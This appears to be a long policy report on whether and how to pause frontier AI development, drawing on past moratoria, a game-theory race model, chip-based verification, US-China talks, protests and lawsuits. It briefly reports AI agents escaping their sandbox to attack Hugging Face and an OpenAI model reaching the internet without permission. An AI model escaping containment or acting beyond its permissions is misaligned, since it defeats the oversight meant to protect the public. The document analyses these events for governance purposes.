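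This is the most encouraging precedent for lifting an AI pause in stages. Scientists restarted the safest work first and used what they learned to decide about the rest. But they could do this because they had a good way to contain mistakes and could measure how well it worked. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their sandbox, and nobody has a figure like one in 100 million for sandboxed agents.

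### Gain-of-function research, twice

After two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in 2012 to stop such gain-of-function work for 60 days. This first moratorium lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

A longer pause began on 17 October 2014, when the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to pause the same kinds of experiments, and let agencies exempt urgent work. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on the research. Officials allowed six months for advice and three for writing the policy, and hoped to finish within a year.

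The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. Federal advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and reported in June 2016, and the White House issued guidance the following January. On 19 December 2017, the health department published its review framework and the NIH lifted the pause (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, NIH, 2017). The pause had stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

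The government had met its own condition exactly, but nobody knew whether the framework worked. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, said he would have liked to see it working as intended before the pause ended, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch found a flaw in one of its eight criteria, which required researchers to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. He pointed out that some questions, such as whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, have no safe method at all, so a project designed to answer one would always meet this criterion.

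The framework also applied to few projects. HHS, the health department, later listed only three that had gone through its review, including two that the pause had delayed. Scientists may have proposed little of this work, or the definition may have missed much of it.

Sanders and Casar's AI pause would end once a new department had staff and rules. It could similarly last longer than its sponsors expect and still end before anyone had tested the rules.

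A second suspension followed in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered guidance for suspending federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

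Even then the suspension continued. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will end only when agencies have published guidance and an independent review body exists. The deadlines for these steps fell in October and November. The new policy also forbids federal money for any project that meets its definition of dangerous research, so for those projects the pause has become a ban.

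### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series so far. That summer a technical conference in Geneva concluded that a system for detecting tests was feasible. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He would have renewed the suspension each year under a permanent agreement, as long as an agreed inspection system was installed and working.

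The moratorium nearly failed at the start. Talks opened on 31 October, and a week later Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. Under his offer, the United States could have resumed testing at once, but it held back and the Soviet tests stopped. *Time* reported that in 1959 Eisenhower extended the suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

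The formal US commitment to pause nuclear testing expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce any tests in advance. The moratorium lasted another twenty months, mainly because neither side wanted to resume first. France, which was not part of it, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

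The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, after a moratorium of nearly three years, and President Kennedy ordered underground tests four days later. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The Soviet Union had probably started preparing for the tests before it broke the moratorium, and the United States had openly continued weapons research and laboratory experiments throughout. An AI pause that stopped only large training runs would similarly leave developers free to prepare for the end of the pause.

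The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. The inspection system meant to make a lasting suspension possible was never set up. But the talks eventually produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

### Whaling, since 1986

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Its members promised to assess the whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other limits. They did much of the scientific work, and in 1994 accepted a method for calculating how many whales of an abundant species hunters could safely take. But they never agreed on how to inspect the hunt, and many governments had come to oppose commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were.

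The limits stayed at zero because changing them takes a three-quarters majority. At the commission's meeting in October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and several other countries proposed a resolution that would have reopened the way to commercial whaling. It was dropped on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). The same majority rule also hinders opponents of whaling. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* reports that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short.

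Countries that wanted to hunt whales avoided the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling. Norway objected formally at the start, so the zero catch limit never bound it. Japan left the commission in 2019. Norway, Japan and Iceland still hunt whales commercially, although Iceland's government plans a bill that could permanently end the practice there.

The whaling moratorium is the best evidence for Bostrom's worry that a pause might never end. FLI's statement and MIRI's draft share the features that kept it going: the restriction continues by default, and some of its supporters would object to the activity even if it were safe. An advocate might answer that the moratorium has been good for whales and that keeping it too long does little harm. An AI pause that held back cures for disease for forty years would do far more harm.

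### The treaties in Finke's survey

Finke surveyed eight weapons and environmental agreements and found that none sets out criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. The table covers six of his cases and New START, which he discusses under START. It corrects two of his details: the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is three months, not six, and Japan gave notice in the naval treaty's thirteenth year, not after 24 years.

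| Treaty | What it limited | How it could end, or how a party could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Size and guns of warships | One party's notice, given two years ahead, ended it for all, but not before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons | A decision on extension after 25 years; three months' notice after extraordinary events | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
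| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | No end date; six months' notice after extraordinary events | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | No end date; three months' notice after extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| START (1991) | Long-range nuclear weapons | 15 years, with extensions of five; six months' notice after extraordinary events | It ran its full term and expired in December 2009 |
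| New START (2010) | The same | 10 years, with up to five more; three months' notice after extraordinary events | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |

The naval treaty is nearly an exception to Finke's finding, because one party could end it for everyone by giving notice. It also resembles a cap on training compute more closely than anything else on his list, because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers until a further treaty in 1930. A compute cap would similarly encourage developers to compete on algorithms and data.

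Governments have interpreted "extraordinary events" broadly, because each decides for itself what counts. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". The Soviet Union, the only other original party, had ceased to exist ten years earlier. When North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the international nuclear inspectors. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and many treaty members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

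### How far the precedents apply to AI

Nearly all the pauses that were meant to end when officials or negotiators finished a task lasted longer than planned. Only the recombinant DNA moratorium kept roughly to its timetable. It had a meeting arranged in advance and a condition for ending that better containment could satisfy. A six-month AI pause like the one FLI wanted in 2023 might well have lasted longer if its end had depended on finished safety protocols. But an AI pause would face far more pressure to end early than the DNA moratorium did, because few people were losing much money while the biologists waited.

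Genetic engineering had no practical uses when Berg's group wrote its letter, but an industry soon followed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, and the biologist Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976. AI companies already compete for customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are pursuing stock-market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The article argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The ozone agreements are a partial counterexample because they restrained chemical companies that had a great deal at stake. Those companies could sell substitutes, however, and the nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to keep selling its existing models.

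Few developers can build frontier models, so a moratorium on advanced AI would resemble the arms treaties more than the Paris climate agreement, which has 194 parties. Only 57 of them had submitted their new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. Agreement is easier to reach within a small group, but one member can also end it more easily, as Japan and the Soviet Union did.

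AI also changes much faster than anything these agreements covered. The Vienna Convention committed its members mainly to research, and binding limits came only with the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke thinks that order was tolerable because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. He thinks AI progress is not, so his plan starts with the cap.

MIRI cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, if a fixed compute cap lasted as long as the 2014 funding pause, developers could end up training models that would have needed about 32 times as much compute at the start. Over the naval treaty's fourteen-year minimum, the factor would be almost five million. Algorithms may well not improve that fast for that long, especially if a pause restricts research, but no government should copy a fourteen-year term for a fixed compute cap.

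The easiest activities to detect have been the easiest to keep limited. Battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreign agents can watch, and fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere drifts across borders. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground testing, which continued for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union's violation was confirmed only when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it. For AI, a very large data centre is fairly easy to find, but a better training algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' notes. Governments might therefore limit only what they can detect, as they did in 1963, and AI would continue to improve through the research they left out.

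## Whether rival states would keep to a pause

Many opponents of a moratorium accept that the world might be safer if everyone stopped, but they don't believe everyone would. If the United States halts and China continues, China will lead in a technology that may decide military and economic power. Chinese leaders can reason the same way about the United States, so each government does better by continuing, whatever the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2025 that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*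 (2026).

This is a strong objection to PauseAI's advice that the US, or even California, should begin alone, but a weaker one to the joint halt with inspections that MIRI proposes.

### A model of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a moratorium. In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and one of them then builds superintelligence first. If the winner keeps control of its system, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, or more if some of the benefits spill over to the loser. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of size *C*. A state with *C* = 10 thinks a loss of control would be ten times as bad as a safe win would be good.

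A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which the researchers estimate from surveys of AI experts. A state that pauses and wins avoids that risk but moves more slowly. In the researchers' main case, two equally capable states have an even chance of winning if both race or both pause, while a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. That state's expected payoff is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

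The following payoffs come from putting *C* = 1 into their formula. They are for one state, and its rival faces the same choice.

| *C* = 1 | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both states race. Each gets 0.28, although each would have had 0.50 if both had paused. This is the situation that opponents of a moratorium describe. With *C* = 10, the result is reversed:

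| *C* = 10 | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| Race | −0.53 | −1.08 |

Now pausing is better in both columns, though only slightly in the second. The only change is how bad each state thinks losing control would be. Racing is always better when *C* is below about 1.6, and pausing is always better when it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever its rival does, so a joint pause and a race are both stable, and which one results depends on whether the states trust each other.

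If racing keeps the same advantage in speed, a state with *C* = 1 would join a rival's pause once it thought racing carried more than about a 19% risk of catastrophe.

A pause in this model is much milder than the halt MIRI wants, because a pausing state continues towards superintelligence, more slowly but in perfect safety. It still beats a racing rival 18% of the time. If a halt instead stops the work, a state that races alone is certain to win. If each state also values a joint halt at 0.5, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and a joint halt is stable when *C* is above about 2.3. But stopping while the rival races is never better than racing too, however large *C* is, because the rival still has a 15% chance of losing control and the state that stopped has given up its own chance of winning.

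Given that, the second table shows instead that a government terrified of superintelligence has good reason to join a halt but little reason to halt alone, unless its example would persuade the rival to stop or take more care. The model still undermines the claim that a government will always cheat on a joint halt.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited but improving, because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Most of this is weak evidence about Trump and Xi, who would have to agree. Trump said in November that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

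### What inspectors could detect

Inspections make cheating less attractive because they might expose a secret project. With a real halt and *C* = 1, a state that cheats gets 0.70 if nobody notices. If its rival notices at once and starts racing too, it gets 0.28. Keeping to the halt is worth 0.50, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of being caught that early is above about 47%. Inspectors therefore need to detect cheating quickly, but not every time. They also have to avoid false alarms, since a government that wrongly believed its rival was cheating might restart its own programme.

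Large projects are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A site like that needs a major power connection and gives off heat that satellites can detect. But a thousand chips could run in an ordinary industrial building, so to find small sites governments would have to rely more on purchase records, informants and the movements of researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

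Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to count. They are physical objects, while a finished model is a file that a spy could copy. The supply chain for chips is even narrower than the one for nuclear weapons. ASML builds only about 60 of its most advanced chip-printing machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and the German company Zeiss is the only supplier of their optics. Uranium centrifuges also need specialized parts, but most of these have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier.

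This method is weaker because companies already own millions of AI chips that no government has tracked well, and because China is trying to build its own supply chain, which might one day operate without ASML. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was buying few of the Nvidia chips it could still get under licence, and that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Bessent is right, governments could still control new chips through a handful of companies for several years.

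Better algorithms shorten that time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI cites, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Inspectors can easily find a site with 100,000 chips, but they could well miss one with 1,200.

### Breakout time

One proposal, published shortly before Trump and Xi met in September, would set the limit according to how long a cheat would need to build dangerous AI. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, would be at least a year. As long as inspectors could spot an attempt to make a bomb while other governments still had time to react, they did not have to judge whether Iran secretly wanted one.

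For AI, the danger would be a system that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need an estimated two to three years to build such a system. That margin is meant to guarantee at least one year, because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that the true time might be much shorter.

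A pause on AI would be harder to maintain than a limit on uranium enrichment because a capable model helps researchers build its successor, while enriched uranium does not speed up further enrichment. A state that cheated would therefore cover the last fifth of the distance to a dangerous model faster than the fifth before it, and a model that is safe to use may still be too close to that point. The proposal estimates that fully automated self-improvement is one to two years away, which would put today's best models over the limit already. It suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models, which is more than most pause campaigners ask for. Even then, a state that cheated could start from the open models already in circulation.

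Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips. A weaker model with twice as many chips might be about as far from danger as a stronger model with half as many. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, officials would withdraw the strongest permitted model or cut the number of chips. They would have to make such changes often. If a secret team needed three years at first, and that time was proportional to the computing power required, a threefold improvement in algorithms would cut it to one year, and a second to four months.

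The limit is hard to calculate because nobody has measured how far current models are from being dangerous.

 

Nuclear experts could work out Iran's breakout time from the number and speed of its centrifuges, but AI researchers would have to guess at the equivalent for AI, and American and Chinese experts might guess differently. Inspections also could not have prevented the Iran deal's failure. The United States left it in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them a year later.

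### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. Trump claimed in September that it was one to two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). MIRI estimated about six months. The breakout proposal puts the best open models, many of which are Chinese, six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Business Standard reports that by some measures Chinese models are as capable as American ones, and often cheaper. These figures measure different things, and Trump has an obvious reason to choose a high one.

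A six-month lead would give the US little time to halt alone. But Chinese companies might not keep up their present pace if American companies stopped. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies could still catch up with the best American models during a halt, but would have a harder time surpassing them.

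In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large lead has mixed effects on the prospects for a pause. A leader that would win 88% of the time in an even contest prefers to pause, even alone, once *C* is above about 1.4. The follower will not join the pause until *C* is above about 3.6, because racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The government that is behind may therefore be harder to persuade to pause, even when both are equally worried.

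In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted the US to keep restricting China's access to chips and preserve its lead. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place. Its foreign ministry replied to the essay that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook".

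### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they created two boards to manage trade and investment. At the second, in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

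Neither Trump nor Xi proposed a limit on AI development. Before the September meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

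The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which actions count as major and how involved a human must be.

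Trump said the US and China would work together on "moderate regulations" for safety. But in Shenzhen he also said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's official account of the meeting describes no particular mechanism for this. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

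An incident channel resembles the secure lines between officials in MIRI's list of early steps. It could keep either country from mistaking a rogue system for an attack. But it requires neither country to give anything up, so it doesn't show whether either would keep to a pause.

### The United Nations, the G20 and Manchester

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The 22 leaders who endorsed it included those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*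 (2026), they also ask UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain thresholds.

The call for control by Singapore, the EU and other nations is not binding and names no thresholds. It also does not ask for a slowdown, and neither the US nor China signed it, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. The European signatories have some leverage, though, because a pause based on counting chips would depend on the European companies ASML and Zeiss.

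The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, went a little further the next day and called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that they wanted common testing standards and better incident reporting. FLI's response, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), urged every country to halt work on recursive self-improvement and shut its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Even countries that build no frontier models could use the second measure, though a small market would have little influence by itself.

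Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, reported on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Within days, ministers from all the members, including China and Russia, backed the American "Carolina Principles", which favour flexible rules for each sector and advise against new regulators, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Several of these governments signed the Finnish and Norwegian call later that month.

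The principles now go to the G20 leaders for adoption. Their summit is on 14 and 15 December at Trump's resort in Doral, near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so there was no result as of 5 December. Trump and Xi may meet there for a fourth time this year.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would seek a "single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. He now calls the planned agreement the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

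- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these would stop or slow development, though the third could provide some of the inspectors a pause would need. Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. That is a long time to wait if AI is as close to improving itself as he fears. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, he will need American and Chinese approval and is unlikely to make a major move in Miami.

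### What evidence would settle it

Governments could test some of these claims without signing an agreement. The US and Britain could run an exercise in which one hides a chip cluster of known size and the other tries to find it. If investigators regularly found clusters of 1,000 chips within a few weeks, there would be much less reason to fear secret projects. Repeatedly missing clusters of 10,000 would cast serious doubt on MIRI's plan. Researchers could also measure how much a small team can improve a model's training without large experiments, which would show how quickly a limit on chips would become ineffective.

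It is harder to find out how much Chinese progress depends on American models. If several American companies held back new models for a long time, as Anthropic has begun to do, they would learn whether their Chinese rivals slow down too. However, the tighter chip rules could slow Chinese companies at the same time, which would make the result harder to interpret.

The most important unknown is how bad the American and Chinese governments think losing control of AI would be. Speeches are poor evidence, since a leader can talk about human control without giving anything up. Stronger evidence would be either government holding back a valuable model on safety grounds while its rival continued, or letting foreign inspectors into one of its own data centres. The incident channel offers a smaller test, because a government whose own AI system escapes will have to choose between warning its rival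 and hiding an embarrassing failure.

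## Lawful campaigning and nonviolent lawbreaking

Neither Trump nor Xi has proposed a limit on AI development, so advocates of a moratorium are trying to create political pressure for one. Most keep to lawful methods, such as briefing legislators, publishing statements, marching, suing companies and appealing to investors. The group Stop AI also breaks the law openly, mainly by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

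### Briefing legislators

ControlAI believes many politicians would support strict rules if someone explained the danger to them plainly. Its staff meet legislators privately and ask them to sign a public statement, an approach Transformer describes as an "inside game". The group also advertises, and in 2023 it hired a blimp to fly over the AI safety summit in Britain. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its statement, which asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Each signature probably makes the next one easier to get, because politicians afraid of looking foolish can point to colleagues in other parties who have signed.

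That is a good result for a group founded in 2023. But politicians risk little by signing, and Britain still has no such law. The statement's demands are also much weaker than the prohibition on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

PauseAI uses a hypothetical member of the European Parliament to explain why briefings may not lead to action. She hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI and believes most of it, but does nothing because none of her voters has ever written to her about AI and her government is courting the industry for investment. PauseAI says that in February 2026 a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told its conference in Brussels that she agreed with the group but needed more public support.

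PauseAI tries to organise voters whom politicians can see and count. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that a movement impresses politicians through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, even a clumsy letter from a voter is useful because it shows that someone cares enough to write, and experts can supply the arguments. The group also wants an organisation in place before the next crisis, because public anger may last only a few weeks and someone has to turn it into a specific demand.

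It has done this on less than $600,000 in three years, with groups in more than 15 countries. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, started in August 2025 with over $100 million.

### The marches of 2026

In February 2026 PauseAI held what it calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. More than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, according to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper. rf-news' *San Francisco* reports that about 350 people gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in July and marched to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the police closed streets for them. PauseAI and Stop AI supported that march, although PauseAI US had said the previous autumn that it did not work with Stop AI.

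Irreplaceable, a group from outside the AI safety world, organised the 20 October National Walkout to Freeze AI. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had set up the group in August, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Three and a half weeks after the walkout, the campaign group Stop the AI Race held marches in about 20 cities to demand a treaty between the United States and China. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* counts the marches as the group's fourth demonstration since March.

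| Date in 2026 | Where | Turnout | Main demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | More than 300 | Heads of AI companies should publicly support a pause | Yeni Şafak |
| July | San Francisco | About 350 | Mixed: stopping superintelligence, protecting jobs | rf-news |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office | A freeze while Congress and the public set rules | KQED |
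| 14 November | About 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin | About 150 in San Francisco and 100 in Paris | A US-China treaty banning superintelligence | La Nación |
| November | London | Hundreds | An immediate pause and tighter regulation | Yeni Şafak |

Protesters shifted their demands from companies to governments during the year. In February the London marchers wanted chief executives to endorse a pause. By September several of these executives had endorsed slower progress, though Amodei still rejects a pause. The Hugging Face attack probably influenced him far more than the march did. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who marched in San Francisco in November, said he wanted a treaty because if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the US slows down, China does (enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*). Trump and Xi met five days after the marches but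 did not agree to such a treaty.

These crowds are small. The nuclear freeze march that inspired Irreplaceable drew about a million people, roughly 3,000 times as many as the biggest AI march. This is a particular problem for PauseAI, which uses marches to show politicians how many voters care. Two dozen people outside OpenAI could easily persuade a legislator that hardly anyone does, even though about two-thirds of Americans told FLI's pollsters that they supported a pause. One reason for the low turnout, according to Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, is that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

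### The lawsuit of 12 November

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop frontier development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable's education fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The order would also forbid work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight (Legal Reader, *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*). The halt would last until the companies had proved that the technology was under human control (UA.News, *US lawsuit seeks to halt development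 of new AI models*).

The nonprofits rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices and which plaintiffs can use to enforce other laws. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or property, and violating state policies on safe AI and unauthorised access to computers. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the complaint, says it is "patently illegal" to release products that a company knows are unsafe (Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*).

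Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The complaint cites the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. It also cites Anthropic's warning, in a stock-market filing two days earlier, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their technology. This is a clever use of the record, but if executives' warnings can be used against them in court, their lawyers may advise them to stop giving any.

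To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This argument could well succeed, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy.

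Getting the freeze is much harder. A judge would have to decide what makes one model more capable than another, and whether a "current model" includes models a company uses only internally. The order would freeze each company at its own level, so today's leaders would keep their lead over the other defendants, while any developer not named in the suit could carry on. Courts are also more willing to stop a harm that has already begun than one that experts disagree about. A judge who took the July attack seriously might order OpenAI to contain its tests properly and leave the rest of its research alone.

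The companies will probably argue that such a decision belongs to elected politicians. OpenAI did so in 2025, when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company showed it had proper safety measures. Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff's own account, reports that OpenAI called regulating AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. The US Supreme Court was sympathetic to a related argument in 2011, when it rejected a suit by several states that wanted judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions. It reasoned that Congress had already given that job to an environmental regulator. Congress has not assigned frontier AI to any regulator, which helps the nonprofits a little.

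State governments are trying something similar. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states brought their own suits, which seek financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that after Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The filing may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had its own reason to stop that month. One of its models had just got onto the internet without permission.

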